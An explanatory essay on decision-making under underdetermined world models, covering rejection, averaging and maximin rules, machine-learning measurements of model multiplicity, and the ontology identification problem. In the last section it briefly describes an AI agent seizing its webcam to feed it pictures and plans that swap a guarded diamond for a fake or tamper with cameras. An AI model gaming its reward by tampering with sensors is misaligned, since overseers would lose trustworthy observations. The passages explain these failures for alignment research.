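# Underdetermined world models: reject the hypothesis, average its readings, or plan for the worst one

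## The problem and the three options

A world model describes how the world produces an agent's observations and responds to the agent's actions. An agent can be any person, company or computer program that takes in observations, chooses actions and prefers some results to others. Most agents are unsure which world model is right, so they hold several as hypotheses and assign each a probability. Some hypotheses leave things open that can be filled in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination. A reading of a hypothesis is one complete way of filling in what it leaves open, and two readings are incompatible if they cannot both be true. A hypothesis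 is underdetermined if it has several readings that differ in what they predict or in what they imply is valuable.

This underdetermination is harmless as long as the same action is best under every reading. When different readings make different actions best, the agent has three broad options. It can reject the hypothesis and decide using any others it holds. It can weight the readings and choose the action with the best average result. Or it can leave the readings unweighted and choose the action whose worst result across them is best, which decision theorists call maximin. In the numerical example below, each option leads to a different action.

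### How an agent uses a world model

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use "world model" for quite different things, from learned simulators to video generators. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures enough about an environment to help with understanding, prediction or decisions. The formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in a state that the agent may not see directly. The state determines the probability of each observation. The agent then acts, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent receives rewards over time. It can base its actions only on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. It looks for the policy (a rule that maps histories to actions) with the highest expected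 total reward.

A model lets the agent do much of this work before it acts. It takes a candidate action, runs the model forward, and multiplies the utility of each possible result (a number for how good the result is) by the result's probability. Adding these up gives u(a, h), the expected utility of action a if hypothesis h is true. Weighting by the probability of each hypothesis then gives the overall expected utility:

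EU(a) = Σ P(h) · u(a, h), summing over all hypotheses h.

An expected-utility agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, as their model case. AIXI holds a probability distribution over every computable environment and chooses actions with high expected reward under that distribution. After each observation, such an agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying P(h) by the probability that h gave to the new observation and then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

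Both calculations need a definite number from every hypothesis h. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the observation under h. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without it the agent cannot tell how much credit h should get. The expected-utility formula needs u(a, h). An underdetermined hypothesis can leave either number unspecified.

Incomplete hypotheses are worth keeping mostly because complete ones are out of reach. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold an accurate and detailed model of it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add that the world also contains other systems at least as complex as the agent, so no workable list of hypotheses can be expected to include the whole truth. A partial description can still be correct about what it covers.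 *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) starts from the idea that a very complex environment may have some simple features, and that a good forecast should capture them.

The problem arises in AI systems even when nobody builds a world model into them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an outsider can extract from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to harder settings and to less general agents. Such a system has to act even when its model leaves questions open, so it will handle them in some way, whether or not its designers chose that way. Some safety researchers would choose a cautious one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds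 the probability of harm using only the theory for which current probability times predicted harm is largest, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would sum over all the theories.

### Where the readings come from

A hypothesis can have gaps in its predictions. Kosoy's example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every second bit copies the one before it and the other bits are unconstrained. A reading of this hypothesis is any probability distribution over the whole sequence that respects the copying. The free bits might always be 0, come from a fair coin, or be chosen by an opponent. Kosoy calls such a hypothesis an incomplete model and represents it as a convex set of probability distributions, so any mixture of two members is also a member. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a more practical example, a model that fixes the probabilities of a label given an input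 but leaves open where the inputs come from. A good photograph classifier, for instance, doesn't predict which photographs people will upload.

For binary sequences, Kusum writes each of these models as a pair of bounds. After each history σ, the probability that the next bit is 1 must lie between l(σ) and u(σ). Where the copying rule applies, both bounds equal the previous bit, and everywhere else they are 0 and 1. Bounds can also narrow the range without fixing the probability. Kosoy describes a similar model with three possible observations, each with probability at least 0.1. It covers every process the agent observes through a sensor that gives a uniformly random output 30% of the time.

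Later observations can decide between these readings. If the free bits turn out to be 1 about half the time, the reading on which they are always 0 is false. The hypothesis is also testable despite the gap, because one failed copy refutes it. Nor need the gap stop an agent from learning the rule, though some methods can fail. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and Kusum recounts a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that its ordinary form can fail to learn even the copying rule. Kusum then proves that a modified version does learn it, in that its forecasts approach the permitted intervals with probability 1, whichever of the compatible laws is true. So an agent can be confident in h and remain ignorant indefinitely about which reading of h is correct.

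Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a more extreme gap. Some of the programs in AIXI's distribution predict the beginning of a history and then stop, so their probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. One reading of the shortfall is that the agent might die at that point. Another is that the program has run out of predictions, and anything may follow. In their example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, and the reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Each time the agent takes action 2, there is a one-half chance that the predictions stop.

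If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the agent instead survives and keeps receiving at least the environment's minimum reward of 1 per step, always taking action 2 is worth at least 4/3, which makes it the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. An agent that keeps receiving observations after the gap will learn that the death reading was wrong, but no agent can learn that it was right, because it would be dead.

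Other readings agree on every possible observation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main example, taken from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. The difference doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about its future observations, because each action has the same expected utility on both readings. It matters once the agent's utility depends on objects in the model. Demski and Garrabrant discuss what they call ontological crises, in which the things an agent values turn out to be missing from a better model of the world. An agent with the goal of making diamonds may have to work out which arrangements of particles count as diamond, and two answers can make all the same predictions. The agent can still apply Bayes' rule, since every observation has a definite probability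 under h, but it lacks u(a, h), so no amount of evidence for h will help it choose an action.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that theories that look equivalent today may become distinguishable as instruments and background assumptions change. An agent that wrongly treated two readings as permanently equivalent would skip an experiment worth running.

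Finally, a finite dataset may fit many models. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each curve is a complete model with definite predictions, while the underdetermined hypothesis claims only that some curve in the family is right. A new observation rules out infinitely many curves and can separate two that differ somewhere the agent can look, but infinitely many always remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that testing fundamental theories is rarely a matter of fitting curves, so the mathematical fact proves little about physics. The warning applies less to machine learning, where training does fit a function to a finite set of examples, and where researchers have measured how often about equally accurate models disagree on individual cases.

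Philosophers distinguish transient underdetermination, which holds only for the evidence at hand, from permanent underdetermination, which would remain even with all possible evidence. An agent should probably ask first which kind it faces, because waiting for more data can help only if the underdetermination is transient. Even then, the agent has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### The three rules

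Let R be the set of readings of h, and let u(a, r) be the expected utility of action a if reading r is true. To keep the formulas short, suppose that every other hypothesis k has only one reading, with expected utility u(a, k).

Under rejection the agent sets P(h) to 0 and divides the probability of every other hypothesis by 1 − P(h), so that they sum to 1 again. The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ P(k) · u(a, k) / (1 − P(h)), summing over all k other than h.

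The agent can compute this without h, but it needs at least one other hypothesis with positive probability. It rejects h because h is incomplete, even though no observation has counted against it. Wyeth and Hutter describe a gentler version, Solomonoff's normalisation. At each step, the agent uses all the available predictions, ignores any hypothesis that makes none, and rescales the probabilities.

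Under averaging the agent gives each reading a weight w(r), with the weights summing to 1:

V(a) = P(h) · Σ w(r) · u(a, r) + Σ P(k) · u(a, k).

This amounts to splitting h into separate hypotheses, each with probability P(h) · w(r), and maximizing expected utility as usual. The weights are a new input, and they have to come from somewhere other than h.

Under maximin the agent replaces the weighted sum over readings with the minimum:

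V(a) = P(h) · min u(a, r) + Σ P(k) · u(a, k), taking the minimum over r in R.

The agent then picks the action with the highest V(a). The formula puts no weights on readings, but it still weights h and its rivals by their probabilities. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about what h leaves open, and the worst reading of an improbable hypothesis counts only in proportion to that hypothesis's probability. Aryal and colleagues build the same two layers into a working program. A "classical mixture" combines hypotheses with weights, a "Knightian mixture" pools them without weights and takes the worst case, and a programmer can nest one inside the other. (Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, is uncertainty for which the agent has no justified probabilities.) If h has a single reading, averaging and maximin both reduce to the ordinary formula.

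Maximin is often stated for a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a list of readings. Adding all the mixtures of a finite list of readings doesn't change the minimum, because the expected utility of a mixture of two readings lies between the expected utilities of the two. The smallest expected utility of an action over a credal set is called its lower expectation. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst case after seeing the agent's policy. An agent can use maximin without believing that Murphy exists. The lower expectation is a guarantee, and an agent without an adversary will usually do better than it.

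Wyeth and Hutter show that one natural way of computing expected utilities from incomplete predictions is equivalent to taking the minimum over the possible readings, but they say that viewing the gaps as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism about them. An argument for planning for the worst reading has to come from elsewhere, for instance from axioms about rational preference.

### One decision, three answers

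Suppose that h has probability 0.8 and two readings, r1 and r2. A rival hypothesis, k, has the remaining 0.2 and one reading. The agent can take action A, B or C. The columns for r1, r2 and k give each action's payoff in utility, and the last three columns give its value under each rule.

| Action | r1 | r2 | k | Rejection | Averaging, equal weights | Maximin inside h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
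| A | 0 | 2 | 10 | **10** | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4.8** | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | **4.2** |

An agent that rejects h gives k a probability of 1, so it considers only the payoffs under k and chooses A for its payoff of 10. This choice looks odd because the agent was 80% confident in h just before rejecting it, and if h is true, C beats A on either reading, by 4 to 0 or by 4 to 2. No weights on r1 and r2 would make A as good as C, because A's expected payoff is at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

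An agent that averages the two readings with weights of one half computes 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 for B, and chooses B. Most of that value comes from the 10 under r1, and B yields 0 if r2 is the true reading.

For the maximin agent, A is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and B is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. C is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2, the same as under averaging, because it yields 4 under either reading of h. The maximin agent therefore chooses C, although the equal-weight agent assigns it 0.6 less expected utility than B.

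The table fits any of the sources of underdetermination above. The readings r1 and r2 could be two laws for observations that h does not predict, two models that fit the same data, or two accounts of what the agent's goal refers to. In the last case, averaging and maximin both implicitly assume that 10 units of value on one account can be compared with 4 on the other, because both methods compare payoffs across readings.

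## How many models fit the same data: measurements from machine learning

When a model fits a finite set of examples, many other models usually fit them almost as well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Breiman was concerned that statisticians often fit one model and treat it as an explanation of how the data arose. If a second model fits as well but implies a different explanation, they can't tell from the fit which one to believe. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that statisticians therefore can't determine which model generated the data.

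Machine learning researchers can produce such rival readings by the thousand and measure how often they disagree.

### Measures of disagreement

A Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is close to that of a reference model. Let F be the class (all linear classifiers, say), err(f) the share of examples that model f gets wrong, f₀ the reference model and ε the tolerance. Then

R(ε) = { f in F : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε }.

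The reference is usually the most accurate model in the class, although *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) requires only satisfactory performance. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in deployment, because a model with slightly higher training error can have lower error on new cases.

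Marx and colleagues also introduced two measures of disagreement, for models that answer yes or no:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σ max 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)], taking the maximum over f in R(ε) separately for each example i;

discrepancy = max (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)], taking one maximum over f in R(ε) for the whole sum.

Here n is the number of examples, and 1[...] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one model in the set contradicts the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one other model from the set replaced the reference. Because ambiguity here is a percentage, calling it the "ambiguity rate" helps avoid confusion with Knightian uncertainty.

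*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) uses a third measure, self-consistency, adapted from earlier work. A case's self-consistency is the probability that two different models drawn at random from the set make the same prediction for it.

Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points and two yes/no features. The best linear classifiers get 75 of the points right, and there are four different sets of predictions that achieve this.

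| Features | Points | True label | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

Model a is the reference here, and ε is 0. Each model is wrong about one row, and no two are wrong about the same row, so any two models disagree on exactly two of the four rows and the discrepancy is 50%. On every row, at least one model disagrees with model a, so the ambiguity rate is 100%. On each row three models agree and one differs, so 3 of the 6 possible pairs agree and self-consistency is 50%. The same four models therefore look moderately or completely unreliable, depending on the measure.

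Raising the tolerance ε to 0.25 also admits classifiers that misclassify two rows. One of them predicts + exactly when the second feature is 0. Its predictions differ from model a's on three of the four rows, so the discrepancy rises to 75%. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can never exceed 2·err(f₀) + ε, and the example reaches this limit at both tolerances. When the reference model is rarely wrong, the predictions of equally good models can therefore differ from its own on only a small share of rows.

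These measures count only changed labels. For models that output probabilities, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the cases whose estimated risk can change by at least a chosen amount δ. It adds that a system that abstained wherever the models conflict would abstain at the ambiguity rate.

### Finding the models

For a small enough class of models, a program can list the whole Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo cite methods that do this for sparse decision trees and rule sets. Nobody can list every neural network that fits a dataset, so researchers sample them, most simply by retraining the same network with a new random seed. The seed determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

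Researchers can also search for disagreement directly. Marx and colleagues measure the ambiguity rate of linear classifiers by having a solver find, for each data point, the most accurate classifier that contradicts the reference on that point. If that classifier's error is within the tolerance, the point counts as ambiguous. To measure discrepancy, the solver looks for the classifier within the tolerance that disagrees with the reference on the most points. The answer is exact for the whole class if the solver finishes, and the solver still gives upper and lower bounds if it runs out of time.

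Sampling can miss much of the disagreement between models. Marx and colleagues compared their search with a pool of 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in how strongly the fitting procedure penalised large coefficients. On one dataset the pool gave an ambiguity rate of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the search gave 44% and 17%. A larger pool of the same kind might not have helped much, since only one setting varied. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small pools could closely match the ambiguity rates of about 2 million enumerated decision trees if the models in each pool differed in both training data and settings.

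### Conflicting predictions and underspecification

The dataset with the 44% figure comes from ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It has 5,380 records and is used to predict rearrest. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of the training records. Another classifier, less than one percentage point worse, changed the prediction for 17% of people, and for 44% of people at least one classifier within one point of the best changed it. This second percentage, the ambiguity rate, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight such datasets at the same tolerance. In the data on violent rearrest, the ambiguity rate was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people, so the arbitrary choice between models could change the prediction for a much larger share of African Americans.

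Marx and colleagues measured disagreement on the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked what happens when equally accurate models are applied to a different kind of data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models may then behave differently on other kinds of data. Misleading training data are a separate problem, because they would make every retrained copy of a model fail in the same way rather than in different ways.

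D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is a simulated epidemic in which the model's equations are exactly right and only two numbers are unknown: the transmission rate β and the average duration of infectiousness D. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in the model, the first peaks with about 30% of the population infectious at once, and the second with under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fit the algorithm returned depended on its starting guess for D.

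This underdetermination is transient because later data would resolve it, but a government has to decide on restrictions before the peak. In practice, epidemiologists use other kinds of evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus (for D) and surveys of how often people meet (for β).

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of these images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted images. The copies also disagreed more on photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Two copies gave different labels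 to 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary test images from the same categories. Part of this increase occurred because the copies mislabeled roughly three quarters of the photographs with unfamiliar settings, and two copies that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels.

In a third experiment they built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use any one variant in a cluster in place of the others, and each model used a different selection. All the models did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their accuracy on non-British participants varied far more. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the model with the best British test score would have been little better than choosing at random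 for non-British participants.

Such differences can affect actions. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained networks to forecast how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate. They gave pairs of networks the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, and varied only the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The two networks' forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of a typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7%. In eleven of twelve comparisons, switching optimisers changed the forecasts more than rerunning either optimiser with new seeds. Portfolios built by ranking stocks on the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs, but the amount of trading differed by up to 58%, which would matter to an investor who pays for each trade.

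### Prisoners and patients

More recent work on recidivism found less disagreement than the COMPAS figures suggest. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built a dataset of about 17,500 releases and found 78 simple scoring systems that were within one percentage point of the best they had found and had similarly small gaps in error rates between demographic groups. On people released in 2019, two models drawn at random agreed on 91% of predictions, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, even though the points they assigned to each risk factor varied substantially. Most disagreements concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

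Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on average self-consistency, given the number of models and their average error. For 78 models that are wrong 35% of the time, about the test error of the scoring systems that started the search, the limit is 54%. The actual models agreed much more often than that because they mostly made the same mistakes.

The RisCanvi figure to compare with the 44% from COMPAS is the roughly 30% of people on whom the 78 models were not unanimous. The 91% is a rate of pairwise agreement, whereas the 44% counts any dissent at all. Even the 30% makes RisCanvi look somewhat better than it should. The 78 models are only a sample, because the searches that produced them ran out of time, and a sample can miss disagreement. Marx and colleagues' own sample of logistic regressions found only 10% on COMPAS. Singh and Castillo suggest that the RisCanvi models also agreed because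 fewer models were admitted to begin with. For instance, their scoring systems could not lower anyone's risk for having an additional risk factor. If that is right, an agent can reduce disagreement by building in what it already knows.

Singh and Castillo then tried giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigned. Compared with the average single scoring system, this raised accuracy on the 2019 releases from 64.6% to 71.2%. It cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Accuracy rose partly because most released prisoners don't reoffend, so a prediction of "low risk" is often right. Whether the policy is cautious depends on whose losses matter, because it protects prisoners from mistaken high scores but exposes the public to more missed reoffenders.

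When resources are scarce, there can be far more acceptable decisions than the models recommend. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten applicants for five places. Six applicants are qualified, and a model picks four of them plus one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified applicants and 4 ways to choose one of the four unqualified applicants, so 60 selections, including the model's, are equally good.

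They then used a semi-synthetic version of real hospital records to simulate a hospital choosing patients for a care programme from groups of 1,000. Patients qualified if they had enough chronic illnesses in the following year. Jain and colleagues sampled Rashomon sets in four ways: by varying the features, resampling the training data, shuffling the order of the data, and nudging the weights of a trained network. Each method gave hundreds of models or more, but the models often led to the same selections. In one setting, 1,000 networks with nudged weights produced only 26 different lists of patients. Any two lists from a sampled set agreed on about 95% of patients, compared with about 75% for two lists drawn from all those that would have done equally well. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients were on none of the models' lists.

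The 75% figure is a demanding standard. Nobody knows who will qualify until the following year, so a hospital could not have identified the equally good lists in advance, and an agent shouldn't treat each list as a reading that its evidence supports. The patients on no list are more worrying because all the sampled models ranked them low, so comparing the models would not have revealed the mistake.

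### Several explanations of one network

The experiments described so far compare different models. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and asked how many explanations of it were possible. They studied mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to infer a network's algorithm from its internal activity. They used networks small enough for a program to check all or nearly all of the candidate explanations.

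Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They explained it in two ways. In the first, a program ran every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, with the rest of the network removed. It found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, it then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with every neuron's activity. It found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

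The second route starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. In each causal test, the program sets an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would be for another input, makes the matching change to the network's neurons, and checks that the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

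As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, but going beyond four gates didn't lower them significantly further. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues note that these are toy networks and that large language models might differ.

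More data of the usual kind would not help here, because the experimenters already knew every weight and could run any input. It's less clear that the explanations are rival readings in the sense that matters for decisions. If 85 parts of a network can each compute XOR alone, then all 85 statements that "this part suffices" are true. They conflict only if each is taken as the account of how the whole network computes XOR. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "overdetermination" for cases where several explanations are true together, and "underspecification" for cases where the observations are too weak to choose between explanations. It recommends narrowing the class of admissible explanations for underspecification, and more targeted interventions on the network for overdetermination. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need only predict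 and help people control the network. On that view, the number of alternatives matters only if they would lead people to act differently, for example by changing different neurons.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would file compatible accounts. The test case was GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analytic choices, all taken from published implementations, and used a fixed rule to translate each resulting circuit into a short statement. Fewer than half, 7,561, yielded a usable circuit.

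Two of these combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers (41% of cases), and the next to a small circuit mainly in the late layers (28%). Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, statements about which layers mattered differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The analysis therefore detected a real signal, but not reliably enough for an audit.

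Mahale's result is weaker evidence of underdetermination than Méloux and colleagues'. The XOR circuits in Méloux and colleagues' study all reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. The examples that Mahale's circuits got right overlapped no more than expected by chance, so those circuits can't all be equally good accounts of the network. Better methods might eliminate many of them. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task.

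### What carries over to an agent's world model

The number of well-fitting models is a poor guide to how uncertain an agent should be. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) treats two models as different if they label any record differently, and proves that under certain assumptions the size of the Rashomon set approaches B^N, where N is the number of records and B increases with the tolerance. The count therefore grows exponentially with the number of records, mostly because there are more records to disagree about. If B were 1.5, a hundred records would give about 4 × 10¹⁷ models, but fewer than one in a trillion of the possible labellings. More models also don't necessarily mean more disagreement. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, changing one source of randomness at a time.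 Changing the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than changing the data order did, but those networks disagreed more.

Even the effect of noisy data on the size of a Rashomon set depends on how one defines a good enough model. *VAR* (2025) cites theoretical work in which noise enlarges Rashomon sets. *Data as a Lever* (2025) finds that the sets shrink when the classes overlap more, which makes errors more common. The second result assumes that the standard for a good model stays fixed when the data change, so fewer models meet it. An agent that defines its readings as "every model within 1% of the best" should recognize that the 1% is its own choice, and that another defensible choice could change the set and perhaps the action.

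The model class matters in the same way. In the 100-point example, all the disagreement came from allowing only linear classifiers. A decision tree can check one feature and then the other, so it gets all 100 points right, and trees with no errors agree on every point. An agent that finds many conflicting readings of its data may therefore be using a model class too narrow to contain a good model. But enlarging the class can also add new competing models.

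Some models seem equally accurate only because there is too little data to tell them apart. Marx and colleagues held back a fifth of the COMPAS records, about 1,076, for testing. On these, the rival classifier they found by maximising discrepancy disagreed with the reference about 162 people and made about 12 more mistakes. If the two were equally accurate, chance would typically produce a gap of about 13 in either direction (the square root of 162). With 10,000 test records, a real difference of the same proportion would be nearly three times the chance variation, and the agent could probably drop the worse model. But more data from the same population would not separate the four linear classifiers in the 100-point example, because they are exactly equally accurate.

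*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, similarly distinguishes two kinds of missing information. The first is missing because the sample is finite, and better data or algorithms can recover it. The second is missing because the data-generating process, as researchers have described it, leaves out much of the world and treats what it omits as chance, so no sample from that process can recover it. Apicella and colleagues cite a study in which explanations from equally good models became more stable as the training set grew, which fits the first kind.

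A few thousand pixelated photographs could do more to settle how a classifier should treat pixelated images than a million more clear ones. Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed dataset, an agent can often go and collect the kind of data it lacks. But its actions can also take it into situations unlike any in its past, where D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate models diverge most.

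An agent that plans for the worst reading can be too optimistic if it has found only some of the models that fit the data. Adding a model to the set can lower an action's worst-case value but can't raise it, so the minimum over a sample of models is either equal to the minimum over the full set or higher. On COMPAS, the sample of logistic regressions missed more than three quarters of the people whose predictions could change.

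## Readings that differ over what is valuable

The equally accurate models in the previous section made different predictions about things someone could later check, such as whether a prisoner reoffends or when an epidemic peaks. Two readings can also assign the same probabilities to all observations but differ over which outcomes are valuable. Observations can't change the relative probability of two such readings. If an agent starts out thinking one is three times as probable as the other, it will still be three times as probable after a million observations.

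### Looking for diamonds in a world model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since a program only has to count the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside the agent's model of the world, the things its goal refers to.

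Suppose the agent is a version of the idealised agent AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predicted observations. A programmer can interpret the outputs, because they have the same format as the bits from the agent's webcam, but the program can compute them in any way. One program might simulate the room atom by atom. Arbital gives the example of another that simulates a large universe in which a civilisation evolves, then induces that civilisation to predict the webcam's next bits. Nobody has a general rule for reading off the number of carbon atoms from every such program, so the programmer doesn't know where to look for diamonds in a pure sequence predictor. The programmer could easily reward the agent for pictures of diamonds instead, but AIXI could meet that goal by taking control of its webcam and feeding it pictures.

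Arbital suggests limiting hypotheses to a format people can search, such as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A programmer could then look for diamonds by description. "Things bound to four things of the same kind in a tetrahedral pattern" fits both diamond and silicon crystals. Requiring six protons per atom excludes silicon but leaves both carbon-12 and carbon-14, which form the same bonds and differ by two neutrons. The agent can know everything about the neutrons without knowing whether carbon-14 diamonds count. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much people should care about it. Someone could know all the relevant facts about chimpanzee brains and still be unsure. A description also works only if its terms appear in the agent's model, so the six-proton requirement fails if the agent believes only in classical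 atoms, which have no protons.

The programmer could instead show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes them. But a picture has many causes, including a crystal, a surface that reflects light in a certain way, and the camera. If every picture showed a real diamond, the labels fit both the crystal and the reflective surface. The agent could use a scratch test to learn whether an object is diamond or glass, but not whether the programmer's label covers glass copies. An agent that thinks it might be in a simulation has one more candidate for what the label means, because whoever runs the simulation would be a cause of every picture.

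When the candidate readings recommend different actions, Arbital proposes that the agent ask its programmers. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) instead looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function from an old model into a new one. The problem can arise without new physics. Arbital predicts that an agent will find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovers new particles, and after each change the programmer might have to find carbon in the agent's model again.

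### When the agent learns its goal

In comments on the Arbital article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the difficulty is an artefact of the example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. He wrote that everyone agrees this would be a dead end for the goals people really care about. A serious design would learn from its perceptions what a word like "programmer" refers to, and the same process could work out what the word refers to under a new physical theory. Christiano accepted that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world. But researchers who defended the diamond example fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, and he knew of no public statement of it.

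The best reply comes from Christiano's own later work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its learned predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage instead of hand-coding a definition of diamond, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. Some plans would get a high rating by swapping the diamond for a fake or by tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict what the camera would show. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple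 enough for people to know the answer.

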